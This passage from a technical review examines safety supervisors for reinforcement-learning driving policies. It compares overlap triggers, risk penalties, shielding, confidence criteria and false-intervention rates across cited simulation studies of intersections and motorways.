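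If the simulator lets each episode continue after an overlap and records every car's position and speed, the designer can later use the same test runs to calculate the overlap rate for any area and to count actual crashes separately. The supervisor has to be off during these runs, because a takeover changes the rest of the episode.

A larger area also makes some starting positions unusable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff removed 16% of their 2,816 scenarios from recorded motorway traffic because their method found no safe plan at the start. This is reasonable for studying a planner, but on the road other cars sometimes appear already inside the area, and a test without such starts doesn't cover that case.

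### Overlapping frames and infeasible plans

In *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (Tram, Batkovic and colleagues, 2019), an episode fails when the ego vehicle's frame overlaps that of another road user. The definition explicitly allows the frame to be either the size of the vehicle or a safety boundary around it. The simulated cars measured 4 m by 2 m, but the paper does not specify which frame produced the results, so its collision rates are open to the same doubt as those from 2018.

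The group kept the learned policy of 2018 and replaced the controller beneath it with model predictive control. A controller of this type plans the car's movement over the next few seconds, carries out the first step and then plans again. This one planned 100 steps at 30 steps per second, or 3.3 s ahead. The policy's decision sets limits for the plan. Let p be the ego vehicle's position along its path, c the crossing point and Δ a padding. At every moment when the controller expects another car in the crossing, a decision to go requires

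p ≥ c + Δ,

and a decision to yield requires

p ≤ c − Δ.

The padding must at least keep the ego vehicle's body out of the crossing, so Δ acts as a safety-critical area inside the planner.

Sometimes no plan satisfies the limits, for example when the policy has decided to go but the car cannot get past in time. The policy then receives a penalty immediately, before anything has happened. Tram and colleagues intended later warnings to bring larger penalties. With this feedback, training at a single crossing converged after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 40,000 for the older controller.

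An early penalty is only as accurate as the prediction it is based on. The planner assumed that other cars would keep their speed, but a yielding car slows down. The planner could therefore rule out going ahead of a yielding car, and the policy would be penalized for trying it even though the other driver was giving way. Q-learning can make up for some of these errors because the policy also learns from how the episodes actually end.

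The other rewards were 1 for success, −1 for a failure and 0.5 for a timeout. The timeout value is positive to offset the comfort penalties that build up. Ignoring those penalties and discounting, going is better than a certain timeout if the risk of failure is below 25%, almost the same limit as in the 2018 example. With a large frame, the reward can therefore favour a one-in-four chance of an intervention over not crossing.

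The group again reported collision-to-timeout ratios, which can be converted to collision rates in the same way as the 2018 figure. Tram's thesis supports this conversion, because its collision rates for the older controller, 2.8% and 8.3%, are close to the converted rates in the table.

| Controller and test | Success | Collisions as a share of failures | Collision rate | Timeout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
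| Older controller, one crossing | 96.1% | 72% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Older controller, two crossings | 90.9% | 93% | 8.5% | 0.6% |
| Predictive control, one crossing | 97.3% | 45% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Predictive control, two crossings | 95.2% | 76% | 3.6% | 1.2% |

Predictive control more than halved the collisions in both tests, while timeouts rose slightly. Tram and colleagues conclude that planning ahead made the policy more conservative. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the early penalty, because the new controller also considers several cars at once, while the older one kept its distance from only one car. Two crossings remained harder than one for both controllers. The crossings were between 4 m and 40 m apart, and at 4 m a car of that length has no room to wait between them.

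### Penalties for risk

An overlap either happens or does not, but a reward can also charge for danger by degrees. Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at a simulated intersection where an obstacle hid part of the traffic. The policy could stop, creep at 1 m/s or drive at 5 m/s. Its risk penalty uses the two conditions from the previous section, stopping short of the shared patch of road or clearing it in time. If t is the time in seconds between the ego vehicle leaving and the other car arriving, the penalty for clearing is

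R = −((3 − t)/2.9)²

for values of t between 0.1 and 3. It is zero for longer gaps and −1 for shorter ones. A similar curve applies to stopping. The milder of the two penalties counts for each car, and the most dangerous car determines the total. The reward gives risk a weight of 0.8 and speed a weight of 0.2. So once the car can no longer stop in time, a step at full speed costs more than it earns if the gap is under 1.55 s.

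Kamran and colleagues compared this policy with one that received −2 for a collision, 1 for a success and almost nothing in between. They tested both in harder conditions than those in training. The risk penalty raised the success rate from 60% to 80% in dense traffic, from 60% to 100% with severe occlusion, from 50% to 90% with noisy speed measurements and from 90% to 100% with a sensor range of 40 m. These figures do not separate crashes from other failures. The policy without the risk penalty crept forward about a tenth as often as the one with it, and usually drove fast towards the hidden area and then stopped suddenly.

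A third policy followed a fixed rule and crossed only if one of the two conditions would still hold in the worst case. With a sensor range of 40 m, it never moved. The policy with the risk penalty did cross, because its reward let it trade risk against speed and take risks that the fixed rule did not allow. A risk penalty can therefore reduce how often a supervisor has to intervene, but it cannot replace the supervisor.

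*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) uses a risk penalty based on a fixed clearance, the RSS distances and, at crossings, the time to collision. The policy used a camera and a laser scanner and could also choose its position in the lane. It was trained with a reward for progress, traffic rules, driving style and comfort, and then again with the risk penalty added. With the penalty, the collision rate averaged over three traffic densities fell from 50.7% to 29.6%. The abstract reports this as a 21% decrease, but it is a decrease of 21 percentage points, or about 42% in relative terms.

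The share of runs in which the car left the road rose from 0.1% to 9.7%, so the success rate improved by only 12 points, from 48.6% to 60.7%. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the extra departures as a necessary trade-off. This trade-off is a poor one for a supervisor that reacts only to overlaps between road users, because a car leaving the road on its own does not trigger the supervisor. The 2018 and 2019 studies could not have shown this effect, because their cars followed fixed paths.

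The group also dropped the penalty for timeouts so that the policy would not learn to avoid long waits. If a policy is penalized for every second it spends behind an obstacle, driving into the obstacle can eventually bring a smaller total penalty than waiting. Larger safety-critical areas make this worse because they lengthen the waits.

Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe the training method closest to the overlap criterion in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They predict where the cars will be over the next moments, enlarge each car's rectangle by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, and check for overlap with the separating-axis test. An overlap adds to a cost kept separate from the reward. A separate network estimates the future cost of each action, much as a Q-network estimates future reward. If the estimate is above a threshold, the program adjusts the action in up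 to 50 small steps to reduce the cost.

The results below are averaged over left turns, right turns and driving straight on. "Frozen" means that the car neither collided nor arrived within 25 s.

| Training method | Collisions | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| With a penalty for coming within 0.5 m of another car | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| With the overlap cost | 7.6% | 1.7% |
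| With a network better suited to varying traffic | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| With that network and the overlap cost | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The penalty for closeness barely helped, probably because it came too late, since a car at the study's target speed of 9 m/s covers half a metre in less than 0.06 s. The overlap cost halved the plain method's collisions, and the better network reduced them further. Leng and colleagues count contact and leaving the road as collisions, so they used larger areas for training than for testing. This is sensible because it keeps the reported rate close to a crash rate.

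### Training with the supervisor switched on

The supervisor can itself take part in training, where researchers usually call it a safety layer or a shield. With masking, it removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. With replacement, the policy chooses freely and the supervisor exchanges an unsafe choice for a set fallback action. With projection, it substitutes the safe action closest to the one chosen. Wang and Althoff do this by finding the control inputs u that minimise

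Σ ‖uₖ − vₖ‖²,

where vₖ is the input that the policy wanted at step k. The resulting path must avoid the reachable sets of all other road users and end in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely.

Wang and Althoff argue that penalties can make a policy safer but cannot guarantee safety, whereas these three methods can if the predictions of other road users are correct. Masking also has other uses. In the 2019 study, Tram and colleagues used it to remove the option of following a car that did not exist. In 2018, choosing that option had earned the policy a penalty of −1.

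The most informative comparison is of lane changes on German motorways. Krasowski and colleagues placed a simulated car in recorded traffic and masked every action whose path might meet the reachable set of another vehicle. If no action passed the check, a cruise controller with a proven safe distance took over. They trained one network with memory and one without, each with the supervisor on and with it off, then tested each trained version with the supervisor on and off. The table gives the figure for the network with memory first.

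| Supervisor in training | Tested with the supervisor off | Tested with the supervisor on |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1.3% and 0.8% collisions; goal reached in 95.0% and 97.1% | No collisions; goal reached in about 87% for both |
| On | 23% and 27% collisions | No collisions; goal reached in 87.5% and 75.4% |

These counts leave out collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause. The recorded cars could not react to it, and some ran into it from behind.

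Training with the supervisor on needed one million steps instead of three million. But each step took 5.46 s instead of 0.112 s, mainly because the program had to check every possible action and not just the chosen one. Overall, training took about 16 times as long.

The supervisor reduces progress far more at intersections. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff applied masking to recorded traffic at three intersections in Aachen. One set of checks covered distances within lanes and during lane changes. The other kept the ego vehicle out of the intersection whenever another car might occupy it. The ranges below cover the test results at the three intersections.

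| Checks | Goal reached | Collisions caused by the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44–75% | 1.4–7.2% |
| Lanes only | 55–76% | 1.9–4.6% |
| Intersection only | 30–52% | 2.4–4.9% |
| Both | 25–30% | 0% |

The car with the full supervisor caused no collisions, but it reached its goal in fewer than a third of the tests. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this mainly to cautious assumptions about what other drivers might do, and expect that adding urban traffic rules would help. They left out a fourth junction because the car mostly stopped there. They also left out pedestrians and cyclists, and gave the car exact positions and an unobstructed view. The overlap proposal was made for intersections, where these results suggest that a strict guarantee can leave the car waiting most of the time.

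On the motorway, the policy that Wang and Althoff trained with projection never caused a collision or left the road, even during training. It also learned faster than an unprotected policy, which spent roughly the first third of its training crashing or driving off the road. But one round of checks took 473 ms on average, longer than the 400 ms between the car's replanning steps. The software would have to be faster before a car could use it, and Wang and Althoff expect that removing its Python interfaces would help.

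### Whether the policy comes to rely on the supervisor

In the lane-change tests, policies trained with the supervisor relied on it heavily. Without it, they collided in 23% and 27% of tests, compared with about 1% for policies trained alone. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the supervised policies had never been in dangerous situations with high penalties, so they had not learned to deal with them. The supervisor therefore has to prevent 18 times as many collisions with one network, and 34 times as many with the other, as it would if the policies had trained alone. If it misses the same share, crashes will increase by the same factors.

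Tests with the supervisor on do not reveal this problem. When Wang and Althoff ran their supervisor with random actions in place of a policy, the car caused no collisions and reached its goal in 24% of the scenarios. Causing no collisions under supervision is therefore no evidence that the policy can drive, so a designer also needs to test the policy in simulation with the supervisor off.

In simulation, the simplest remedy is to train the policy without a supervisor and add one afterwards. In the lane-change study, a policy trained this way and then supervised caused no collisions and reached the goal as often as the best policy trained under supervision. It also remained competent without the supervisor. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that this approach reduces neither performance nor safety. The main reason to train under supervision is then to speed up convergence or, on real roads,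 to avoid crashes during training. This evidence comes from one study of motorway scenarios lasting about 12 seconds, so it may not apply to intersections, where policies have to negotiate with other drivers.

### What a penalty for interventions does

When the supervisor replaces an action, training has to record the replacement. Suppose the policy tries to pull out, the supervisor brakes, and nothing bad follows. If the program credits this result to pulling out, the policy learns that pulling out is harmless. A penalty for each intervention corrects this.

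Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −λ for an action that the supervisor rejected, and ended the episode in both cases. Suppose that going now triggers an intervention with probability q, while waiting leads to a certain crossing whose discounted value is d. Going is better if

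q < (1 − d)/(1 + λ).

With d = 0.9, the policy accepts up to a 5% chance of an intervention if λ is 1, and up to 2% if λ is 4. Even without a penalty, it accepts only up to 10%, because an intervention ends the episode and forfeits the reward for the goal.

The policy is also penalized for false interventions, which a cautious supervisor makes often. In this study the supervisor assumed, for example, that a car was approaching at the speed limit from the nearest point hidden from view. Deep Q-learning with λ = 1 learned to stay well clear of situations where the supervisor would intervene, and took 20.0 s on average to cross, compared with 7.7 s for a fixed rule that always took the fastest permitted action.

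The policy triggered far fewer interventions than the fixed rule. Kamran and colleagues measured intervention by summing the squares of the emergency jerks and dividing by the number of test runs, which gave 10.8 for the policy and 83.6 for the fixed rule. They capped the emergency jerk at 5 m/s³, so one step of intervention at full strength adds 25 to the sum, and the figures are equivalent to about 0.4 and 3.3 such steps per run.

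Much of the delay was avoidable. The group also trained a version that learns the whole distribution of future rewards instead of the average, so a user can choose after training how heavily to weight the worst outcomes. At its most comfortable setting, it crossed in 11.7 s with an interference score of 10.0, and at its fastest, it crossed in 9.8 s with a score of 25.0. All these figures come from 30 test scenarios, which for this version had no measurement noise and few cooperative drivers.

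The supervisor was on in all of these tests, so they do not show whether the penalty produces a policy that can drive alone. The same is true of the Aachen experiments, in which the policy lost 10 points whenever no regular action was safe and the fallback took over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zoon, 2021) examines more directly whether a policy can learn not to propose actions that the supervisor would overrule. Its two methods both worked, but only on a straight road. One added made-up experiences to the training data, and the other changed the error measure that training minimises.

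A penalty for interventions covers only the dangers that the supervisor detects. Kamran and colleagues' reward has no separate term for a crash, so a crash that the supervisor failed to foresee would bring no penalty. A policy trained this way may need fewer interventions, but the supervisor may miss a larger share of its remaining failures, which would lower the coverage. The designer should therefore also penalize crashes, and detect them from the simulator's exact positions rather than the supervisor's measurements.

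## Deciding when the supervisor takes over

A supervisor that takes over early has more room to prevent a crash, but it interrupts the policy more often in situations the policy would have handled. The 2018 proposal used the overlap as the trigger, while other designs react to earlier signs of trouble. The table lists four triggers, roughly from earliest to latest.

| Trigger | What the supervisor has to know | Failures it misses |
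|---|---|---|
| The policy is unsure of every action | How much several estimates of each action's value differ | Mistakes on which the estimates agree |
| The planner finds no feasible plan | How the car can brake and steer, and where other road users will go | Dangers beyond the planning horizon, and road users who depart from the prediction |
| An overlap is predicted | Present positions and speeds, and a forecast of everyone's movement | Sudden changes of speed or direction after the forecast |
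| An overlap has occurred | Present positions and speeds | Cases in which the area is too small or a road user appears inside it |

None of these triggers reacts to a road user that the sensors fail to detect.

The order in which these criteria trigger is not fixed. A planner that looks 3.3 s ahead, like the one in the 2019 study, can run out of plans well before a one-second forecast shows an overlap. A check of whether the car can still escape at all may trigger later than that forecast. If the safety-critical area covers the full stopping distance, an overlap is already a kind of prediction, because it means braking will soon be insufficient.

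### The confidence criterion

Ordinary deep Q-learning gives one value for each action and no indication of how reliable that value is. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a confidence criterion for a simulated truck on a motorway. In the same year Hoel and colleagues applied it to intersections similar to those of the 2018 study. The intersection version works like this:

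1. Ten networks learn to estimate the Q-values. Each step of experience enters each network's memory with a probability of one half, so the networks learn from different samples.
2. Each network has a partner with random weights that training never changes, called a fixed prior. The estimate of network k is Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β·pₖ(s, a), where f is the trained part, p the fixed part and β = 1. In familiar situations, training adjusts f until the sum fits the data, so the ten estimates agree. In unfamiliar ones, the random parts still show and the estimates scatter.
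3. For every action, the program divides the standard deviation of the ten Q-values by their mean. This ratio is the coefficient of variation, c_v.
4. The program discards every action with a c_v above 0.2 and takes the remaining action with the highest mean.
5. If no action remains, the car gives way. For this manoeuvre the acceleration limit rises from 5 to 10 m/s², and the limit on jerk no longer applies.

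If the ten estimates for an action average 0.8, for example, the action passes as long as their standard deviation stays below 0.16.

Hoel and colleagues chose the threshold using test episodes that resembled the training. In these episodes, the c_v of the chosen action averaged about 0.04, and its 99th percentile was 0.15. A threshold of 0.15 would have been too low because the car makes four decisions per second, or 40 in a ten-second crossing. If 1% of decisions independently raised an alarm, a third of those crossings would contain at least one.

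Without the criterion, the trained policy still collided occasionally in these test episodes. In one case it braked too late and could no longer avoid the other car. The c_v had risen clearly just before, while the policy was choosing the wrong actions, and with the criterion switched on the car braked in time. The criterion removed all collisions from the test episodes, but there were only 100 episodes, and even a true collision rate of 3% would produce no collisions in that many about one time in twenty. The group had also used similar test episodes to set the threshold.

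In a harder test, the other cars drove at up to 20 m/s, compared with desired speeds of 8 to 12 m/s in training. The criterion prevented most of the collisions, and the share of episodes with an alarm grew with speed. In one example, a car approached at 20 m/s and the policy's Q-values indicated that the ego vehicle would get across first. As the ego vehicle neared the last point where it could still stop, c_v exceeded 0.2 for every action, and the fallback prevented the crash. Hoel and colleagues do not present the criterion as a guarantee, and they expect a separate safety layer to remain underneath. They suggest that the criterion could reduce how often that layer has to act.

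The selection rule can also choose a dangerous action, because it filters actions only by uncertainty. Suppose the ten networks predict a crash if the car drives on and give that action similarly low Q-values, but their Q-values for every other action vary widely. Driving on is then the only action that passes, so the program selects it instead of the fallback. An action with a negative mean Q-value also has a negative c_v, so it passes the 0.2 threshold however much the Q-values vary, unless the program uses the absolute value. Requiring a minimum Q-value would prevent the program from selecting such actions.

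### Confident mistakes

The spread of the estimates measures how much the networks disagree, so it can be low even when they are all wrong. Ten networks trained in the same simulator can all learn the same mistake. If every simulated car that slows to walking pace goes on to stop, all ten learn to pull out in front of slow cars, and they will still agree when a real driver speeds up again. Faulty measurements have the same effect. If the sensors report 10 m/s for a car doing 14 m/s, the input resembles the training data, so c_v stays low and the policy pulls out.

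*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) shows how common confident failures can be. It sorted 113,000 simulated drives by uncertainty, measured by running a network repeatedly with some neurons switched off at random. In the most uncertain tenth, 14.96% of drives failed, meaning that the car collided, left the road or did not reach the goal, compared with 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth. The failure rate rose steadily with uncertainty, so uncertainty was a good predictor of failure.

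It would still be a weak trigger by itself. A supervisor that took over in exactly the most uncertain tenth of drives would miss 38% of all failures even if the failure rate in each of the other nine tenths were as low as 1.01%. In addition, 85% of its takeovers would be false interventions.

Some risk also remains when the networks' estimates are right. Suppose that pulling out succeeds 90% of the time, for a reward of 1, and ends in a collision 10% of the time, for a reward of −1. Ten well-trained networks all estimate the average reward of 0.8, so c_v is close to zero and the action passes despite the 10% chance of a collision. This uncertainty comes from chance, so more training data will not reduce it.

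Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, dealt with this by making each network estimate the whole distribution of future rewards. They set one limit for the variance between the networks and another for the variance of the rewards, and a backup policy takes over if either is exceeded. In the example, the variance of the rewards is 0.36, while a crossing with a certain outcome has a variance of zero. The program checks only the preferred action and switches to the backup policy if that action fails, so it no longer searches the remaining actions for one that happens to pass.

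Variance also rises when outcomes are good but unpredictable, such as when a crossing may be quick or very quick. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids this by measuring variance only among the worst outcomes. It uses this measure to decide when a policy in training should receive expert advice, but the measure would also suit a supervisor.

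A supervisor can also learn what the Q-values look like before a collision. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) recorded a trained policy's Q-values as it drove and trained a separate classifier to recognise the episodes that ended badly. Such a monitor can catch a confident mistake if similar ones occurred in its training data. In 1,000 test episodes of simulated motorway driving, it predicted 40 of 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms. It predicted every failure on two classic toy problems, so success on simple benchmarks is weak evidence of how well a monitor will work in traffic.

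Detecting wrong measurements requires a different check. *Integrity-Gated Eco-CACC* (2026) describes a design for fuel-saving driving at traffic lights that scores how well the estimated situation agrees with several sensors and with the traffic rules. If the score falls below a limit, a safe fallback takes control, regardless of the driving program's confidence. This check could catch the false speed reading for the car reported at 10 m/s, provided another sensor measures its speed correctly.

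### When no feasible plan is left

A planner can show that the policy's choice is dangerous even when the policy is confident. But if the supervisor waits to take over until no safe plan exists from the car's current position, it will have no safe plan to carry out. It therefore has to check that a safe plan exists from the car's next position and keep a plan in reserve.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) builds a supervisor on this principle. At each step, the supervisor calculates where the policy's action would take the car and tests several hundred random plans from there. If at least one is safe, it lets the action pass and stores the safest plan. If none is safe, it rejects the action and follows the plan it stored one step earlier.

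The stored plan is still valid because the rejected action never happened. If every plan ends with the car stopped in a safe place, the car can follow the stored plan to its end and stay there. By induction, the car then remains safe indefinitely, provided that the supervisor found a safe plan at the start and its time horizon covers the full stopping time. The proof also assumes that the planner's predictions are exact, which is never true of predictions about human drivers.

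The search may overlook a safe plan and cause a false intervention. Park and colleagues limit this risk through the number of samples,

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

When the supervisor intervenes, with probability at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of the plans it might have drawn were safe. With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 757 samples. The bound covers only plans that the search might draw. If the samples all steer left and the only safe route is to the right, the supervisor intervenes needlessly even though the bound holds. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and their method spreads the samples over several escape routes. It intervened in 4,672 of the positions they tested around a set of obstacles, compared with 5,730 for a search that concentrated on one route.

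A car may still avoid a crash when its planner fails to find a plan. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined simulated cases in which their planner found no way out and the car braked as hard as it could. Only 17.1% of these cases ended in a crash with the road user that had set off the alarm. For safety, the planner treated every vehicle as larger than it was, so many of the collisions it predicted were near misses.

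### What a short delay costs

To improve a driving policy, RoG-DAgger has an expert program take over in dangerous moments while the policy drives in a simulator, then trains the policy on what the expert did. The expert takes over when braking along the planned path would no longer prevent a collision but another path or speed still would. The collision must also be less than 1 s away, or less than 1.5 s away if the planner confirms the result in two of four consecutive frames.

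Zhong and colleagues varied the time of takeover and counted crashes. At the normal time, 11.1% of takeovers ended in a crash with the road user that had triggered them. Taking over 0.3 s later raised this to 28.0%, while taking over earlier brought no clear improvement. These percentages do not carry over to a supervisor on the road, because the takeovers happened in simulation, for training, and the expert that took over received exact positions.

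The sensitivity to delay is physically plausible. A car at 10 m/s covers 3 m in 0.3 s. If braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it just short of an obstacle, braking 0.3 s later means it hits the obstacle at 6.9 m/s (25 km/h). Escape routes also disappear quickly. In recorded runs that ended in a collision, the expert had a collision-free plan in 95.4% of the states between 1.6 and 2 s before contact, but in only 58.0% of those in the last 0.4 s.

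The group also ran four triggers on the same recordings without letting any of them act. One raised an alarm when the policy steered differently from the expert, and another when the expert braked and the policy did not. A third did so when it predicted a collision within 1 s, assuming everyone kept their speed and direction. The group's own trigger raised an alarm when braking was no longer enough to avoid a collision. For each trigger, the table shows when the first alarm came in 276 episodes that ended in a collision, and how many of 699 collision-free episodes contained an alarm.

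| Trigger | In the last 2 s | Earlier | Never | Alarm without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering differs | 39 | 235 | 2 | 618 |
| Expert brakes, policy does not | 14 | 259 | 3 | 660 |
| Collision predicted at constant velocity | 138 | 133 | 5 | 416 |
| Braking no longer suffices | 180 | 40 | 56 | 204 |

Zhong and colleagues count alarms more than 2 s before the collision as errors, because an early takeover deprives the policy of instructive situations. By that standard, their own trigger is clearly the best. For a supervisor, however, a missed alarm is worse than an early one, because an early takeover may still prevent the crash, while a missed alarm leaves the policy in control. Neither the group's trigger nor the constant-velocity forecast would be good enough by itself. The group's trigger missed 20% of the collisions and the forecast missed 2%, but the forecast raised alarms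 in 60% of the collision-free episodes, compared with 29% for the group's trigger. Many of the missed collisions involved objects such as open car doors, which extended beyond the simulator's outline of the vehicle.

A supervisor that waits for an actual overlap needs no forecast, so it cannot be affected by a wrong guess about another driver's intentions. But the area must be large enough to provide the extra time that a forecast would have given. At a crossing, this approach can fail even when the area extends one full stopping distance around each car, as the earlier example showed.

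### False interventions

Park and colleagues tested their supervisor at a simulated intersection with three, four or five cars, with 100 cases for each number of cars. The supervisor prevented every crash, so it must have intervened in every case that would otherwise have ended in one. It also intervened in cases that would have ended safely, and those interventions were false.

| Cars | Crashes without the supervisor | Crashes with it | Cases with an intervention | False interventions |
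|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 | 23 |

With five cars, the supervisor intervened needlessly in more than a quarter of the harmless cases. A single controller drove all the cars in this test, so the supervisor did not have to predict what other drivers would do. With human drivers, it would need wider margins and would probably intervene more often.

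As the policy improves, a larger share of the supervisor's interventions are false. The motorway monitor of Zolfagharian and colleagues detected 68% of the collisions and raised an alarm in 4.9% of the harmless episodes. Suppose a supervisor with these rates monitors a policy that would crash in 0.85% of crossings. In 10,000 crossings, it would detect 58 of the 85 impending crashes and intervene falsely 485 times, or about eight times for each useful takeover. If the policy's crash rate fell to 0.1%, there would be about 70 false interventions for each useful one. A trigger that was acceptable for an early version of the policy can therefore become a nuisance for a later one.

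Many false interventions can still be worthwhile if they do little harm. Let p be the probability that the policy is about to crash, e the share of such crashes that a takeover prevents, and h the probability that a needless takeover causes an equally serious crash, for example from behind. Taking over reduces the number of crashes if

p·e > (1 − p)·h.

With e = 0.9 and h = 1/500, this holds whenever p exceeds 0.22%. By this measure, hundreds of false interventions are acceptable for each crash prevented. Passengers would not tolerate that many, and an operator may then be tempted to switch the system off, as Uber had done with emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

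False alarms do less harm when the reaction to them is milder. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an autonomous racing vehicle that reduces its speed in five tiers as the uncertainty about the track ahead grows. Slowing down also shortens the stopping distance, so the supervisor needs less room if it has to take over. Hoel, Wolff and Laine mentioned such a sliding scale in their motorway study but used a hard threshold.

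### Triggers adapted to the policy

A fixed distance rule treats a skilled policy and a poor one alike. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, compare what would happen if the policy stayed in control with what the supervisor could achieve. Their program simulates possible futures up to 9 s ahead, beginning with those in which the policy keeps driving. It takes over if

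Q(s, a) − Q_π(s, a) > 1,

where Q_π is the value of leaving the policy in control and Q that of the best alternative. The car earns 5 points for each 0.75 s without a collision, so nine safe seconds are worth about 46 points after discounting. The supervisor therefore steps in when the policy carries roughly a 2% higher risk of an immediate crash than the alternative. It may do so only when the gap to the car in front is also shorter than the RSS distance.

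Cao and colleagues ran 15,000 half-minute simulations for each combination of policy and supervisor, in deliberately aggressive motorway traffic. In the first row, the benchmark is an RSS supervisor that can only brake, and the interventions are hard brakes. In the other rows, the benchmark uses reachable sets, and both supervisors can also change lanes. Interventions are given per 1,000 km.

| Policy | Collisions, benchmark | Collisions, adapted | Interventions, benchmark | Interventions, adapted |
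|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following, braking only | 61 | 54 | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Car-following, with lane changes | 66 | 43 | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| Human-like | 106 | 78 | 167.7 | 80.5 |

The drop from 61 to 54 collisions could be due to chance, but the other two drops are larger. Interventions fell substantially in every row. A better trigger can therefore reduce both crashes and false interventions, whereas moving an existing trigger's threshold reduces one but increases the other.

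The drawback is that the supervisor now relies on a simulation of both the policy and the surrounding traffic. If the simulated drivers are too cooperative, Q_π is too high and the supervisor takes over too late. The supervisor also needs the new version of the policy after each retraining, or it will evaluate the old one.

### Setting the threshold from data

Hoel and colleagues set their threshold from normal driving, which limits false interventions but does not measure how many dangerous situations the trigger will miss. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of electricity grids, instead collects states in which the learned controller performs much worse than a reference controller, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them falls below it. With a share of 5%, the fallback takes over in 95% of those states in the calibration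 data. A driving supervisor could use the same rule, but the designer would first have to collect enough situations in which the policy fails.

Testing different thresholds in complete drives shows the combined effect. *GEMINUS* (2025) is a driving model that selects a specialised network for each type of scene and falls back on a general one when the selection is too uncertain. Its driving score was highest with the threshold at 0.5, halfway between the settings that always and never use the general network, and was lower at thresholds on either side.

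Conformal calibration turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. The designer collects n errors, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. If the next error comes from the same source as the others, it will be no larger than the margin with probability at least 1 − α. For 500 errors and α = 0.1, the margin is the 451st error.

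Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, applied this to already trained cruise-control policies. Their supervisor changes an acceleration command if it predicts that the car would enter the margin, and it updates the margin during the drive. They ran 2,400 simulated drives, some with a heavier car, a slope or weaker actuators, and the car kept the required following distance throughout in 94.3% of them. With a standard supervisor that assumed a single vehicle model, the figure was 74.4%, and that supervisor changed commands more often, in 8.11% of steps compared with 6.63%. No collisions occurred with any supervisor in this comparison, so the benefit was in keeping the distance.

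Calibration accounted for only part of the gain. In a controlled comparison, adding the margin raised the share of safe drives by 4.5 percentage points. The best result, 99.0% safe drives, came from a supervisor that had no calibrated margin but allowed for eight different vehicle models. Updating the margin during the drive was not clearly better than using a well-chosen fixed one. The fixed margin kept 162 of 180 test drives safe, compared with 158 for the updated margin.

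The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time, and a drive in this study had up to 500 steps. It weakens when traffic differs from the calibration data, which the supervisor can cause by changing the situations the car gets into. Turning the bound on the error into a bound on safety would require a margin 1.8 times as large as the one used for the 94.3% figure. Zhou and colleagues state these conditions and do not claim to have certified the complete system.

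### Handing control back

A supervisor that returns control as soon as the danger has passed may have to take over again immediately. Suppose it brakes until the gap to the car in front is just long enough. The policy then accelerates, the gap becomes too short and the supervisor brakes again. With four decisions per second, the car could alternate between accelerating and braking several times in a few seconds.

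Park and colleagues' supervisor returns control as soon as it finds a safe plan after the policy's proposed action. This keeps interventions short and is covered by their safety proof, but it doesn't prevent rapid switching. The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. For example, a supervisor that takes over at a gap of 5 m might return control only at 7 m. A policy that then closes the gap at 1 m/s would take at least two seconds to trigger another takeover. With the confidence criterion, the supervisor could take over when c_v exceeds 0.2 for every action and return control once an action's c_v has stayed below 0.15 for one second.

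Another option is to set a minimum duration for each takeover. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) adds a supervisor to a driving model that processes images and text. After a takeover, the fallback keeps control for a minimum number of steps, drives 40% slower and leaves 5 m to the car ahead. The triggers never fired on the study's benchmark, so this rule remains untested. The supervisor affected driving there only through permanent limits on steering and throttle.

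A minimum duration for the fallback can be dangerous at a crossing. If the car brakes and stops with its front in the other lane, it would have to stay there until the timer runs out. The supervisor should instead check at every step whether the policy's next action leads to a safer state than continuing the fallback.

The opposite problem is a takeover that never ends. If the policy's uncertainty is high because the crossing traffic is unusually fast, it will stay high while that traffic continues, even with the car safely stopped. The supervisor then needs a time limit, after which it requests human help or tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the car can remain.

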